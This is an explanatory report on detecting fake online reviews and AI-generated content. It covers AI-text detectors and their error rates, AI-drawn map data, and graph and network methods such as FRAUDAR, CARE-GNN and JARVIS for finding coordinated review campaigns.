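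The participants were right 50.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They labelled 35.8% of the fake reviews as fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones. Their confidence averaged about 67 out of 100, and the more confident participants were no more accurate than the rest.

The researchers then gave the same reviews to seven leading language models of early 2025, three times each. On average, the models caught 9% of the fakes. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, identified one in 75 attempts. Grok-3 labelled every review real and scored 50%. DeepSeek-R1 caught 31% of the fakes but also flagged 61% of the real reviews, so it did worse than chance overall.

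People and models both leaned towards calling reviews real, and the models leaned much further. The higher the star rating, the more often people misjudged real reviews and caught fake ones, as would happen if they simply suspected anything enthusiastic. Human readers are therefore most likely to believe fake complaints, which harm the businesses they target. The models tended to judge longer reviews real, so they did well on long real reviews and badly on long fake ones.

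All of this evidence comes from 50 reviews, 25 real and 25 fake. Having many participants makes the average precise for those 50, but it doesn't make the fakes more representative of those on Amazon. One model wrote all the fakes, for one category of product. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36, probably because a few fakes were very long. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 25 reviews of each kind could detect only a large difference.

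### How a trained detector works

The researchers in that experiment asked chatbots to identify fakes without first training them to do so. A trained detector is a narrower tool. Its developer starts with an existing language model and thousands of texts labelled "human" or "AI".

The model takes a labelled text and produces a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's settings slightly to move that score towards the correct label. After several passes through the collection, the developer tests the model on texts it was not trained on and chooses a threshold above which it flags a text. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text.

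The model learns on its own which features separate the two sets of texts, and these may be incidental, such as length or the number of commas.

Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, built a large collection of this kind from Google Maps reviews. The human-written reviews date from before 2018, when AI could hardly have written them. For the AI-written reviews, a language model summarised real reviews in a sentence or two, and six models wrote 78,724 new reviews from such summaries in many different tones. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, on 70% of the texts. It reached an F1 score of 99.98% on a further 15% that it had not seen.

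The same detector scored only 30% on Reddit posts, 36% on news articles and 41% on film reviews from RAID, a public benchmark of AI-written and human texts from many sources. These scores appear to average the F1 for AI-written texts with the F1 for human ones, so a detector that always gives the same answer would score about 33% on an evenly split test. A detector that Schäfer and colleagues trained on RAID's news articles labelled every Google review as AI-written.

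The drop to 41% probably overstates the difficulty a review site would have. The detector caught every film review written by ChatGPT and GPT-4. It scored far lower on text from models not tuned for conversation, such as GPT-2, but few brokers would use such models in 2026. A version trained on all the collections together scored above 95% on each, so the detector could learn to handle Reddit posts and news when trained on examples.

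### Why both results can be true

Meng's team and Schäfer's team tested different things. The chatbots judged reviews without being given examples, while RoBERTa had been trained on more than 50,000 AI-written reviews. Salminen's team had already found the same gap between untrained people and a trained program.

The reviews also differed in length. Schäfer and colleagues kept only human reviews of 100 to 300 words, by people who had written at least ten reviews. The 1,000 real Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined averaged 30 words, and a tenth had fewer than four, which is too few for any detector to do much with.

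Schäfer's AI-written reviews also differed from the human ones in obvious ways, with on average about 21 more punctuation marks and 42 more different words. The test reviews were generated from the same instructions as the training reviews, so the detector may have learned the style produced by one research team's instructions as well as the style of AI. A broker would use other instructions, and the platform would not have thousands of labelled examples of the resulting reviews.

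So a trained program can recognise fakes that resemble the ones it learned from, even where people and untrained chatbots cannot. It would be useful to test Schäfer's detector on Meng's 50 reviews or, better, on a few hundred that a broker has sold.

### Newer models and shorter texts

Schäfer and colleagues tested their detector on three models it had not been trained on, Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4. It scored above 99.9% on texts of 100 to 300 words and above 99% on texts of 20 to 100 words. The team generated these texts with the same set of instructions, adjusted for length, so the result shows that the detector works on new models but is weaker evidence that it works when models are used in new ways.

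*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) has the best independent figures for commercial detectors on reviews. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews, and had four models write matching versions of each. Each detector wrongly flagged the following share of human reviews:

| Detector | Amazon reviews | Restaurant reviews | Amazon, under 50 words | Restaurant, under 50 words |
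|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 2.2% | rejected some texts | rejected some texts |
| RoBERTa, open source | 31% | 52% | 29% | 37% |

Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI-written reviews from any of the four models, and GPTZero missed up to 7%. Software sold for disguising AI text made GPTZero miss at least about half of the passages but had little effect on Pangram. The free RoBERTa detector was trained only on GPT-2's writing. Schäfer's detector started from the same underlying model and did almost perfectly on its own data, so a detector's training data seems to matter more than its design.

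The figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to suit the texts they tested it on, which a platform could not do in advance. Also, a rate of 0.5% on 200 reviews is only one review, so the true rate could easily be two or three times higher.

Language models have since become better at writing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models were given a short, plain request, the detectors missed at most 1% of the passages. When the models were given examples of a particular author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Most of the misses were in scientific writing and very few in fiction. The test did not include reviews, and its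 passages were much longer than a typical review.

Chatbots have become much better detectors too. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 language models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI-written ones, mostly of 150 to 300 words. Models from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time. Those from 2026 were right 93.7% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human texts. The models between these two groups, including GPT-4o, were right about 60% of the time. GPT-4o wrongly flagged human texts fairly often in this study but called most of the short reviews in Meng's study real, so its bias seems to depend on the material.

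Meng's finding that language models cannot detect AI-written text is therefore out of date for longer texts, and perhaps for reviews as well, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Text from newer models is also harder to detect. The 2026 models missed 13% of what other 2026 models wrote, compared with about 6% or 7% of older models' text. Yuan and colleagues found that models have no consistent advantage in judging their own writing, so a platform would gain little by asking ChatGPT whether ChatGPT wrote a review.

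The models also had to explain their verdicts. GPT-4o mentioned a regular structure for 91% of the AI texts it caught, but for only a third of the ones it missed. Specific details often led the models to mistake AI text for human writing. In Ott's experiment, concrete details about the room had helped to identify the honest guests. Language models can supply such details too, and the Singapore regulator found local detail in Reputifly's fakes.

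A model's developer could also watermark its output by adding a faint statistical pattern to the choice of words, which software with the right key can detect. Meng and colleagues say that current watermarks do not work on texts as short as reviews, since a few words leave too little room for a pattern. Most of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested had no watermark switched on.

### What a flag is worth

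A detector that catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones may still be too imprecise to act on, because precision again depends on how common AI-written reviews are. If 1% of a million reviews were AI-written, the detector would correctly flag 9,000 reviews and wrongly flag 9,900.

| | If 10% are AI-written | If 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 100,000 | 10,000 |
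| AI-written reviews flagged | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| Human-written reviews | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| Human-written reviews flagged | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 91% | 48% |

In the second case, more than half of the flagged reviews are the work of people. In general, if p is the share of AI-written reviews,

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)).

When AI text is rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more of the AI text. At 1% prevalence, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision from 48% to 50%. Keeping recall at 90% but halving the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5%, Pangram's figure for Amazon reviews, lifts precision to 65%. At 2.5%, Pangram's rate on very short restaurant reviews, precision falls to 27%.

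Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages as AI-written. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a detector with no errors in 495 tries could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag almost 6,000 of 990,000 human-written reviews.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that users of a detector first choose the highest false-positive rate they will accept, called a policy cap, and then set the threshold to meet it. Users can then compare detectors by how much AI text each one misses under the same cap. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram's miss rate hardly changed. The cap should also depend on what a platform does with flagged reviews. A platform that deletes them all needs a very low cap, while one that uses flags to decide which accounts to examine more closely can tolerate more false positives.

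### AI wording and honest customers

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not reliably identify fake reviews, because honest customers use AI too, and the buyers whom agents recruit on Facebook may well write their false praise themselves.

Suppose that 100,000 of the million reviews in the table are AI-written, that 40,000 of those are fake, and that people wrote another 50,000 fakes by hand. The detector still flags 99,000 reviews, including 36,000 AI-written fakes and about 500 handwritten ones. It is very good at detecting AI writing, but as a detector of fakes it has a precision of 37% and a recall of 41%. The shares of AI-written and fake reviews here are invented, but for AI wording to be a good test of honesty, the great majority of AI-written reviews would have to be fake, and most fakes would have to be AI-written.

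Jabarian and Imas distinguish between text that a model wrote entirely, a non-native speaker's draft that it rephrased, and a draft in which it only corrected the grammar. Current detectors mostly give a single score that doesn't show which of these happened. This limitation matters more to Google, whose rule is about genuine experience, than to Yelp, which bans AI-written reviews as such.

Accurate details don't prove that a review is genuine either, because Lambency's fakes had them. Text detectors can't assess the wordless one-star reviews that some businesses receive before an extortion attempt.

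*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* compares groups of reviews instead of classifying individual ones. Its finding that ratings fell after language model launches is based on Trustpilot's "verified" reviews, which the site could link to a confirmed transaction or experience, and its unverified ones. The unverified reviews became more negative relative to the verified ones, and new models accounted for most of the effect. The comparison helps rule out events that would affect both groups, such as a postal strike. But it can only suggest that AI is being used somewhere on the site, so a moderator still wouldn't know which reviews to remove.

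### Review photographs

A photograph used to be decent evidence that a customer had visited a business. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a survey of image generators documented up to October 2026, vendors now describe tools that produce photorealistic images, render readable text in many languages, and edit one part of a picture. Someone could therefore ask for a picture of a hair in a plate of noodles or a cracked phone screen.

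There seems to be no good test yet of how well platforms or people recognise AI-made photographs in reviews. The nearest work, *Multimodal Detection of Fake Reviews Using BERT and ResNet-50* (Veluru, 2025), describes a detector for fake reviews rather than for AI-made photographs specifically. It was trained on review text and 21,142 photographs that users had uploaded to food, hotel and shopping sites. The detector analyses the text and picture separately and then combines the results, so it can flag, for example, extravagant praise next to an unrelated or poor-quality picture. A generated photograph made to fit the review would have no such mismatch.

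Some image generators attach provenance metadata, a hidden record of how a picture was made. This record can show that an image is AI-made, but a missing record proves little. A faker with access to real photographs, as Lambency had, also doesn't need to generate any.

Generated images can mislead people about places as well as products. In 2026 Google withdrew an image-generation tool from Google Earth after people spread misleading reconstructions made with it.

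### AI-drawn buildings and roads

Most AI-made data on OpenStreetMap is a good-faith attempt to map things that exist. A model traces building outlines or roads from satellite or aerial pictures. Microsoft and Meta have published large collections of these tracings. A mapper can load them into an editing program, compare them with the pictures, correct them and upload the result. Mappers call this AI-assisted mapping, and it can fill in places that have few volunteers.

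Between 2021 and 2023, at least 5.6% of new buildings and 0.8% of new principal roads on OpenStreetMap came from AI-assisted mapping. The true shares could be higher, because mappers do not always say where their data came from. According to HeiGIT's summary of *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap*, a study by researchers in Heidelberg and Brno, three-quarters of the AI-generated buildings are in the United States, Nigeria, Algeria, India and Kenya. The researchers identified these buildings by the source tags that companies ask mappers to add. They left out roads because they could not identify them this way.

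Frančula, in *Roads Generated by Artificial Intelligence in OpenStreetMap*, notes that importing AI data without declaring its source goes against the project's principles. Declaring the source also matters in practice, because if volunteers later find that a model regularly mistook dry riverbeds for roads, they need to know which roads came from that model.

Node spacing can help identify AI-drawn roads. A person tracing a road clicks once for each node and tends to add many on bends, fewer on straights, and fewer still when tired. Software spaces nodes more evenly. *Discerning Undeclared AI-Generated Data in OpenStreetMap* compares Microsoft's AI-drawn roads with volunteers' roads and finds that the number of nodes for a given length is fairly uniform in Microsoft's data but varies a good deal in the volunteers'.

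One simple measure of this variation is the standard deviation of the node density divided by its average. In a made-up example, five AI-drawn roads have 20, 21, 19, 20 and 20 nodes per kilometre, which gives a ratio of about 0.03. Five roads drawn by volunteers have 8, 35, 14, 50 and 18, which gives a ratio of about 0.6. The method needs a batch of roads because a single road with 20 nodes per kilometre could belong to either group.

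The timing of edits can also help identify AI-assisted roads. A mapper who accepts ready-made roads can probably add them much faster than one who traces each by hand, and some areas may gain many roads soon after a company releases new data. Francis Andorful and colleagues trained machine-learning models to recognise AI-assisted roads and got better results when they included information about time. But according to HeiGIT's summary of *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*, these time patterns change quickly, so a detector that relies on them would need frequent retraining.

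The models were most accurate on collections made entirely by people or entirely by AI, and less accurate on real edits, which mix the two. A mapper who accepts an AI-drawn road may straighten one end, add nodes to a bend and join it to the next street. The road's spacing is then partly regular and partly irregular, and its timing is partly that of a person at work. The correct label can also be unclear. A road with two nodes moved is still basically the machine's, but after fifty changes most people would call it the mapper's. AI-polished reviews present the same difficulty.

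How much people correct AI data seems to vary. Across the map as a whole, AI-generated buildings receive fewer later changes than human-drawn ones, according to HeiGIT. In one area of Nigeria, however, mappers had modified 82% of Microsoft's buildings after adding them. HeiGIT's *AI-assisted mapping* describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI-drawn roads to 37 student mappers in Ghana. Some unknowingly received the same area, so that the researchers could compare their corrections. The researchers also want to learn whether mappers who trust the AI check its output less carefully.

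The source tags used to train and test such detectors also have a weakness. *Machine Learning Classification of AI‐Generated and Human‐Mapped Buildings in OpenStreetMap* (2026) examines whether buildings with AI source tags have distinctive shapes, using more than 9 million outlines in 15 cities. An AI-drawn building without such a tag would presumably count as human-mapped in this comparison, making any difference in shape harder to detect.

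### Judging quality instead of origin

Map users mostly care whether a building is in the right place and has the right shape, whoever drew it. *Addressing GeoAI Governance* (Niroshan and Carswell, 2026) applies this principle in a prototype that measures the geometry of AI-generated building outlines in Dublin and compares it with fixed thresholds. The program accepts good outlines, rejects bad ones, and sends doubtful ones to a person to review on a web map.

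In the test, the program accepted 93.6% of the buildings automatically, which cut the amount people had to review about 14-fold. It needs no reference map, so it can check outlines as they arrive. That would be valuable where the map is mostly empty, but the thresholds would need testing there, since the prototype covers one urban area in a rich country. *A Comprehensive Shape Quality Metric to Evaluate AI-Generated Building Footprints* proposes a general score for the same purpose that weighs an outline's complexity against its stability.

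Niroshan and Carswell's program checks only geometry and leaves names and other tags to people. It therefore cannot detect whether a building exists or whether its name field contains an insult. It may work well for its intended purpose of keeping badly drawn AI data off the map, but it would probably accept a neat rectangle drawn in an empty field.

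## How are coordinated reviewers detected from their behaviour?

A broker can now get different wording for every fake review at almost no cost, but still has to post each one from an account, at a particular time, on a client's page. Platforms record these details and can compare accounts to look for patterns that independent customers would rarely produce. Most methods for finding these patterns depend on brokers reusing accounts, which they do because believable accounts are scarce.

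### What a single account shows

An account's age is the simplest signal. Sybil accounts are often new, but every honest reviewer also starts with a new account and one review. A long history doesn't prove that a reviewer is honest either. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* that platforms are usually more cautious with new users, but their results suggest that some experienced Amazon reviewers post many fakes.

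Another signal is rating deviation, the gap between an account's rating and the average of everyone else's. Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012), in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, divide this gap by four, the largest possible on a five-star scale. A one-star review of a restaurant that otherwise averages 4.6 scores 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. A paid five-star review of a product that averages 4.4, as the Amazon products advertised on Facebook did, scores only 0.15. The measure therefore detects attacks much better than paid praise, but it also flags honest customers who had a bad meal at a good restaurant.

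A burst of reviews can have innocent causes. Suppose a café gets two reviews a week on average. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of twelve or more in one week is about 1.4 in a million. Among ten million such cafés, about 14 would get that many in any given week by chance. In practice, bursts are more common than this, because cafés appear on television and tourists come in summer. Examining the accounts in a burst can help to explain it, since spammers tend to appear in bursts with other spammers and genuine reviewers with other genuine reviewers.

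Location can expose an account that reviews businesses too far apart for one customer, like one profile that reviewed a mechanic in west London and a bail bondsman in Connecticut. Platforms can also see which accounts share a device or an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *EGGS* (2020) describes research on Dianping, a Chinese site similar to Yelp, that linked reviews, users and IP addresses and classified them together. But innocent users can share a connection too, such as a family at home or guests on a hotel's wifi. Outside researchers can rarely use this signal, because companies keep IP addresses private.

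### Accounts that work together

Mukherjee, Liu and Glance found three Amazon reviewers who looked genuine individually and suspicious only when compared. Each had reviewed the same three software products and nothing else. They gave every product five stars and posted all nine reviews within four days, soon after the products appeared. The texts did not resemble one another, and other shoppers had voted five of the nine reviews 100% helpful.

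Mukherjee and colleagues looked for coordinated groups using frequent itemset mining, a method for finding things that often occur together, such as bread and butter in shopping baskets. They searched for sets of at least two accounts that had all reviewed the same three or more products, and found 7,052 in data on 53,469 reviewers and 39,392 products. Many were coincidences, since plenty of people have reviewed the iPod, the iPhone and the iPad.

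The researchers then measured how each group behaved. One score was based on the time between a group's first and last reviews of a product. It falls from 1 for reviews posted on the same day to 0 at a cut-off of 2.87 months (about 87 days), which the researchers estimated from their data. Reviews four days apart therefore score 1 − 4/87, or about 0.95. Other measures covered group size, the number of products members had reviewed in common, how early they posted, how far their ratings differed from other people's, and how much text they copied.

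Eight employees of two online shopping companies judged 2,431 of the groups over about eight weeks. Their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Judging groups was considerably easier than judging single reviews, because the judges could compare a group's members.

Finally, a program called GSRank scored groups, members and products together. A product's score rises when suspicious groups have reviewed it, which raises the scores of the members who reviewed it and, in turn, of their groups. The program repeats the calculation until the scores settle. It reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.93. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used only the wording of the groups' reviews had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.72.

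The 0.93 may be inflated because Mukherjee and colleagues gave the judges a list of warning signs, including reviews posted close together, and the program measured several of the same things. The method also misses groups that have worked together only once or twice.

### Spreading suspicion through the graph

A reviewer-business graph is a network with a node for every account and every business, and a link for every review. Two accounts that have never interacted are connected if they have reviewed the same plumber, so the platform can use evidence about one to assess the other.

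*Opinion Fraud Detection in Online Reviews by Network Effects* introduced FraudEagle, which uses the links and whether each review is positive or negative. Shebuti Rayana and Leman Akoglu extended it in 2015 with SpEagle, which also gives accounts and businesses starting scores based on signals like those above. Both use belief propagation, a method that passes evidence along the links of a network.

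As an example with invented numbers, suppose an account's starting score gives it a 10% chance of being fake, or odds of 1 to 9. It has given five stars to a business that probably buys reviews. If a fake account would do this 90% of the time and an honest customer 30% of the time, the review triples the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. After two more five-star reviews of such businesses, the odds are 27 to 9, a 75% chance.

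The account's higher score then makes the businesses it praised more suspicious, which affects their other reviewers, and so on until the scores barely change. When the program passes evidence from an account to a business, it leaves out whatever came from that business, because the two would otherwise keep raising each other's scores. Evidence can still return to the business through other accounts, so the final scores are more useful for ranking accounts than as exact probabilities.

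Linking reviewers through the businesses they praise can cast suspicion on genuine customers. A restaurant that has bought 30 reviews may also have 400 real customers, and those who praised it are linked to it in the same way as the fake reviewers. Their other reviews usually help clear them, because few will have praised several businesses that buy reviews, but someone who has reviewed only that restaurant has no such evidence in their favour.

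Later researchers improved slightly on these methods. *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) links reviewers directly to one another and reports an AUC of 0.754 on Yelp reviews from Chicago, compared with 0.742 for a competing method. At 0.754, a detector would rate a fake review as more suspicious than a genuine one about three times out of four.

### Searching for dense blocks

A broker who uses the same accounts for many clients creates a block, a set of accounts and businesses with an unusual number of links between them. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a program to find such blocks even when the accounts also post ordinary-looking reviews as camouflage. In its simplest version, every review has a weight of 1, and

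density = links inside the block / (accounts + businesses in the block).

If 50 accounts each review the same 20 businesses, the block has 50 × 20 = 1,000 links and 50 + 20 = 70 nodes. Its density is 1,000 / 70, or about 14.3.

Now suppose that each account also reviews 30 other businesses to look normal. This adds 1,500 links to the graph, but they all go to businesses outside the block, so the block still has 1,000 links, 70 nodes and a density of 14.3. If the other businesses are 1,500 different places, adding them to the block would give it 2,500 links and 1,570 nodes, a density of only 1.6, so the program would still pick the original block. If all 50 accounts instead review the same 30 famous restaurants, the enlarged block has 2,500 links and 100 nodes, a density of 25. The accounts then stand out even more, but the block also includes 30 innocent restaurants.

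A broker can lower the density by spreading the work over more accounts. In every row of this table, each of the 20 clients still gets 50 reviews.

| Accounts | Reviews by each account | Links | Nodes | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 70 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 120 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 220 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 accounts, the block is no denser than one formed by ordinary customers, but the broker needs 20 times as many accounts. Recruiting many people on Telegram, as Reputifly did, could have this effect if each of them posts only a few reviews. The method also misses attacks on a single business, because the blocks they form are too sparse. For example, fifteen accounts that each give the same restaurant one star form a block with 15 links and 16 nodes, a density of 0.9.

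A review site has too many possible blocks to check them all. FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph, removes the node with the fewest links, recalculates the density, and repeats this until nothing is left. It then returns the densest set it found. Hooi and colleagues proved that this set is always at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph. If the graph contains the block with density 14.3, FRAUDAR will return a set with density at least 7.1. Unless honest reviewers also form sets that dense, the result must include part of the campaign.

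The researchers recommend giving less weight to reviews of popular businesses, because honest people also review them in large numbers. A review of a business with d reviews gets a weight of 1 / log(d + 5). Camouflage does not change this weight for the broker's clients, since it adds no reviews to their pages. Giving less weight to accounts with many reviews would be a mistake, because a fake account could then look less suspicious by posting more.

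Hooi's team added 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products to a sample of real Amazon reviews. FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 once the fake accounts had reviewed at least 4% of the possible pairs of account and product. This held with and without camouflage, and when the fraud came from hijacked accounts of real users. On a 2009 copy of Twitter's follower network, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links present. The team checked 125 accounts from each side and classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. The block was therefore suspicious, but FRAUDAR's result would be a poor basis for banning every account in it.

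### Neural networks that resist camouflage

FRAUDAR uses one fixed rule, whereas a graph neural network learns from labelled examples how to combine a node's features with those of its neighbours. The simplest versions average the neighbours' features, which makes them vulnerable to camouflage. Suppose a fake review has 20 neighbours in the graph, of which two are fakes with a suspicion score of 0.9 and 18 are honest with a score of 0.1. The average is only 0.18, which makes the fake review look honest.

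*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes CARE-GNN, a system that discards misleading neighbours before averaging the rest. A small network first uses each review's own features to predict how likely it is to be fake. The system then keeps only the neighbours whose predictions are closest to that of the review in question. In the example above, keeping the closest 10% would leave the two fakes, and the average would be 0.9.

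The system also learns what share of neighbours to keep, starting with half. After each round of training, it raises the share slightly if the neighbours it kept have become more similar to the reviews in question, and lowers it otherwise. It does this separately for each kind of link, because some kinds are more informative than others. In the Yelp data, the graph linked reviews by the same user, reviews that gave the same business the same rating, and reviews of the same business in the same month. Reviews by the same user usually had the same label, fake or genuine, but only about 5% of a fake review's neighbours with the same business and rating were also fake.

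CARE-GNN reached an AUC of 0.757 on Yelp reviews and 0.897 on Amazon users. Four general-purpose graph networks scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on the same Yelp data, little better than guessing, so removing misleading neighbours mattered there. On Amazon, the small network that used only an account's own features did about as well as the whole system, so the links added little. The scores are somewhat inflated because Dou and colleagues report the best test results from training. Many newer graph networks have appeared since these 2020 results, but researchers have often tested them on the same two datasets.

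### Whose labels?

The Yelp labels in such datasets come from Yelp's own filter. ODDS's *Dataset Information*, from Stony Brook University, describes a widely used collection of 608,598 restaurant reviews. The dataset labels the 13.22% that Yelp filtered out as fake and the rest as genuine. It also labels anyone with at least one filtered review as a spammer, which applies to 23.91% of the reviewers. ODDS calls these labels "near" ground truth because the filter is not perfect.

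Testing a program against such labels measures how well it imitates Yelp's filter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the filter removes 130, of which 60 are fake and 70 honest. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 fakes, but the benchmark would count only 60 as correct and the other 40 as false alarms, for a precision of 60% and a recall of 46%. A program that copied the filter, including its mistakes, would get 100% for both. Yelp's actual filter hides more reviews by less established users, as Singhal and Pacheco found. A detector trained on its decisions can learn the same bias and score higher on the benchmark because of it.

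The Amazon labels that Dou and colleagues used are weaker still. They labelled users honest if more than 80% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and fraudulent if fewer than 20% were. But shoppers had found many of the reviews in the suspicious group from 2012 very helpful, and Mukherjee and colleagues showed that ranking groups by helpfulness was a poor way to find fakes. Honest reviews can also be unhelpful, such as one that just says "ok".

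### Products caught buying reviews

He et al. avoided the problem by comparing products whose sellers they had seen buying reviews on Facebook with competitors that appeared beside them in Amazon's search results. Alma Economics later used the same products and the same kind of network for the British government's estimate.

Products with bought reviews are closely connected in this network because their sellers share a small pool of reviewers. The clustering coefficient measures this as the share of pairs of a product's neighbours that are linked to each other. Four neighbours make six pairs, so if five of those pairs share a reviewer, the coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83.

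The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. They tried each type of information separately and then all of them together:

| Information | AUC | Accuracy | Buyers caught | Competitors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.890 | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, dates and other metadata | 0.874 | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
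| Images | 0.592 | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Shared reviewers were the best single source of evidence, but only slightly better than the metadata. The stronger reason to use them is that they are harder to disguise. A seller can ask recruits to vary their wording and wait a few days, but cannot easily find recruits who have never worked for other sellers.

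The model's flags would be less reliable across a whole site, where bought reviews are presumably less common than in the study. Just over a third of the study's products had them. If only 5% of a site's products had them, and the best model still caught 83.2% of those and wrongly flagged 11.9% of the others, only about 27% of the flagged products would have bought reviews. Some of the competitors in the study may also have bought reviews through channels the researchers weren't watching, so a few of the flags counted as wrong may have been correct.

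He and colleagues also tried to find buyers without any labels. They sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters by their network features and metadata. Two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers identified the suspected buyers with their own trained model, which relies heavily on the same network features.

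They advise against banning the sellers this method flags. Some of those sellers would be innocent, and bans would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their competitors to get them banned. Lowering a suspected product's place in the search results would remove most of the benefit of cheating and do less damage when the suspicion is wrong.

Two of the same researchers extended this idea in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026). Using only public data, the team recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that brokers had advertised on Facebook. The other 13 may include bursts for products that brokers advertised elsewhere.

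The team then applied the method to Amazon reviews collected in 2023. About one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, appeared to be part of coordinated recruitment. These reviews were not necessarily all fake, because an honest buyer may post in the middle of a campaign. The method's 92.2% recall does not measure how often it flags such buyers.

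### Language models as investigators

The text of a single review gives a language model little evidence of whether it is fake. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese online retailer JD.com that gives the model more. For each suspicious review, the system finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days, comparing meaning, exact words and pictures. It then looks up the accounts, devices and IP addresses behind them and adds other reviews from the same sources at around the same time. The model reads all of this and gives a verdict with reasons. JD.com acts automatically on high-risk cases and sends medium-risk ones to staff.

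On a set of 300,000 reviews, JARVIS had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 90.1%. JD.com's existing system had 95.3% and 83.0%, so JARVIS's flags were wrong about a quarter as often. The network approach of He and colleagues scored 80.3% and 81.5% on the same data, but it was at a disadvantage because they designed it to find products rather than reviews. JARVIS's performance fell more when Lu and colleagues removed the accounts, devices and IP addresses from the data than when they removed the related reviews.

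In live use, JARVIS found 27% more fakes than the existing system and cut the time staff spent on each check by 75%. It runs only when other software finds something unusual or an employee asks for a check, so it doesn't examine all of the more than 1.5 million reviews that JD.com receives each day, and it may miss an attack that prompts neither. The paper doesn't explain how JD.com decided which of the 300,000 reviews were fake. If earlier systems helped to label them, the scores would have the same weakness as the Yelp benchmarks.

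### Campaigns with generated text

Language models can also help attackers by writing the reviews and giving each account a believable history. *TH-GNN* (2026) tested this in simulations on recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers. In one attack, language-model agents posed as customers, with fluent reviews and plausible past ratings, to promote particular items. They evaded detectors that looked for unusual statistics or relied on text alone.

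However, the agents still had to act at certain times and on certain items. A graph neural network that also used timing caught between 82.5% and 84.3% of the fake profiles, so roughly one in six got through. On Amazon clothing data, the item a shopper wanted appeared among the top ten suggestions 20.8% of the time during the attack, and 24.0% after the network filtered out suspected fakes. The simulated attackers probably weren't trying to disguise their timing from this detector, whereas a real broker would once it was in use.

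Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first examine only the ratings, not the accounts. Suppose a product's ratings are normally half four-star and half five-star, and then 20 five-star reviews arrive in a week. Half of them would have to move by one star to restore the usual pattern, so the average shift is 0.5 stars. Random variation in 20 ratings would produce an average shift of about 0.09. Their program subtracts this and records 0.41 as the evidence for that week.

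The method considers who posted only after this step, when it adds 0.41 to the score of every account that reviewed the product that week. An honest customer gets the same increase, but the customer's score should stay low because ordinary weeks have values around zero, some of them negative. An account that works for a broker repeatedly posts in distorted weeks, and after ten like this one its score would be 4.1.

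Guo and colleagues tested the method on historical Amazon reviews with simulated attackers, keeping the fake ratings the same and changing only how many accounts shared the work. The AUC was 0.5, no better than guessing, when no account was reused, and 0.797 with the most reuse. The method is also useful against accounts that avoid posting together. When the attacks included both these accounts and ones that post together, combining the method with a search for accounts that repeatedly act together raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.874.

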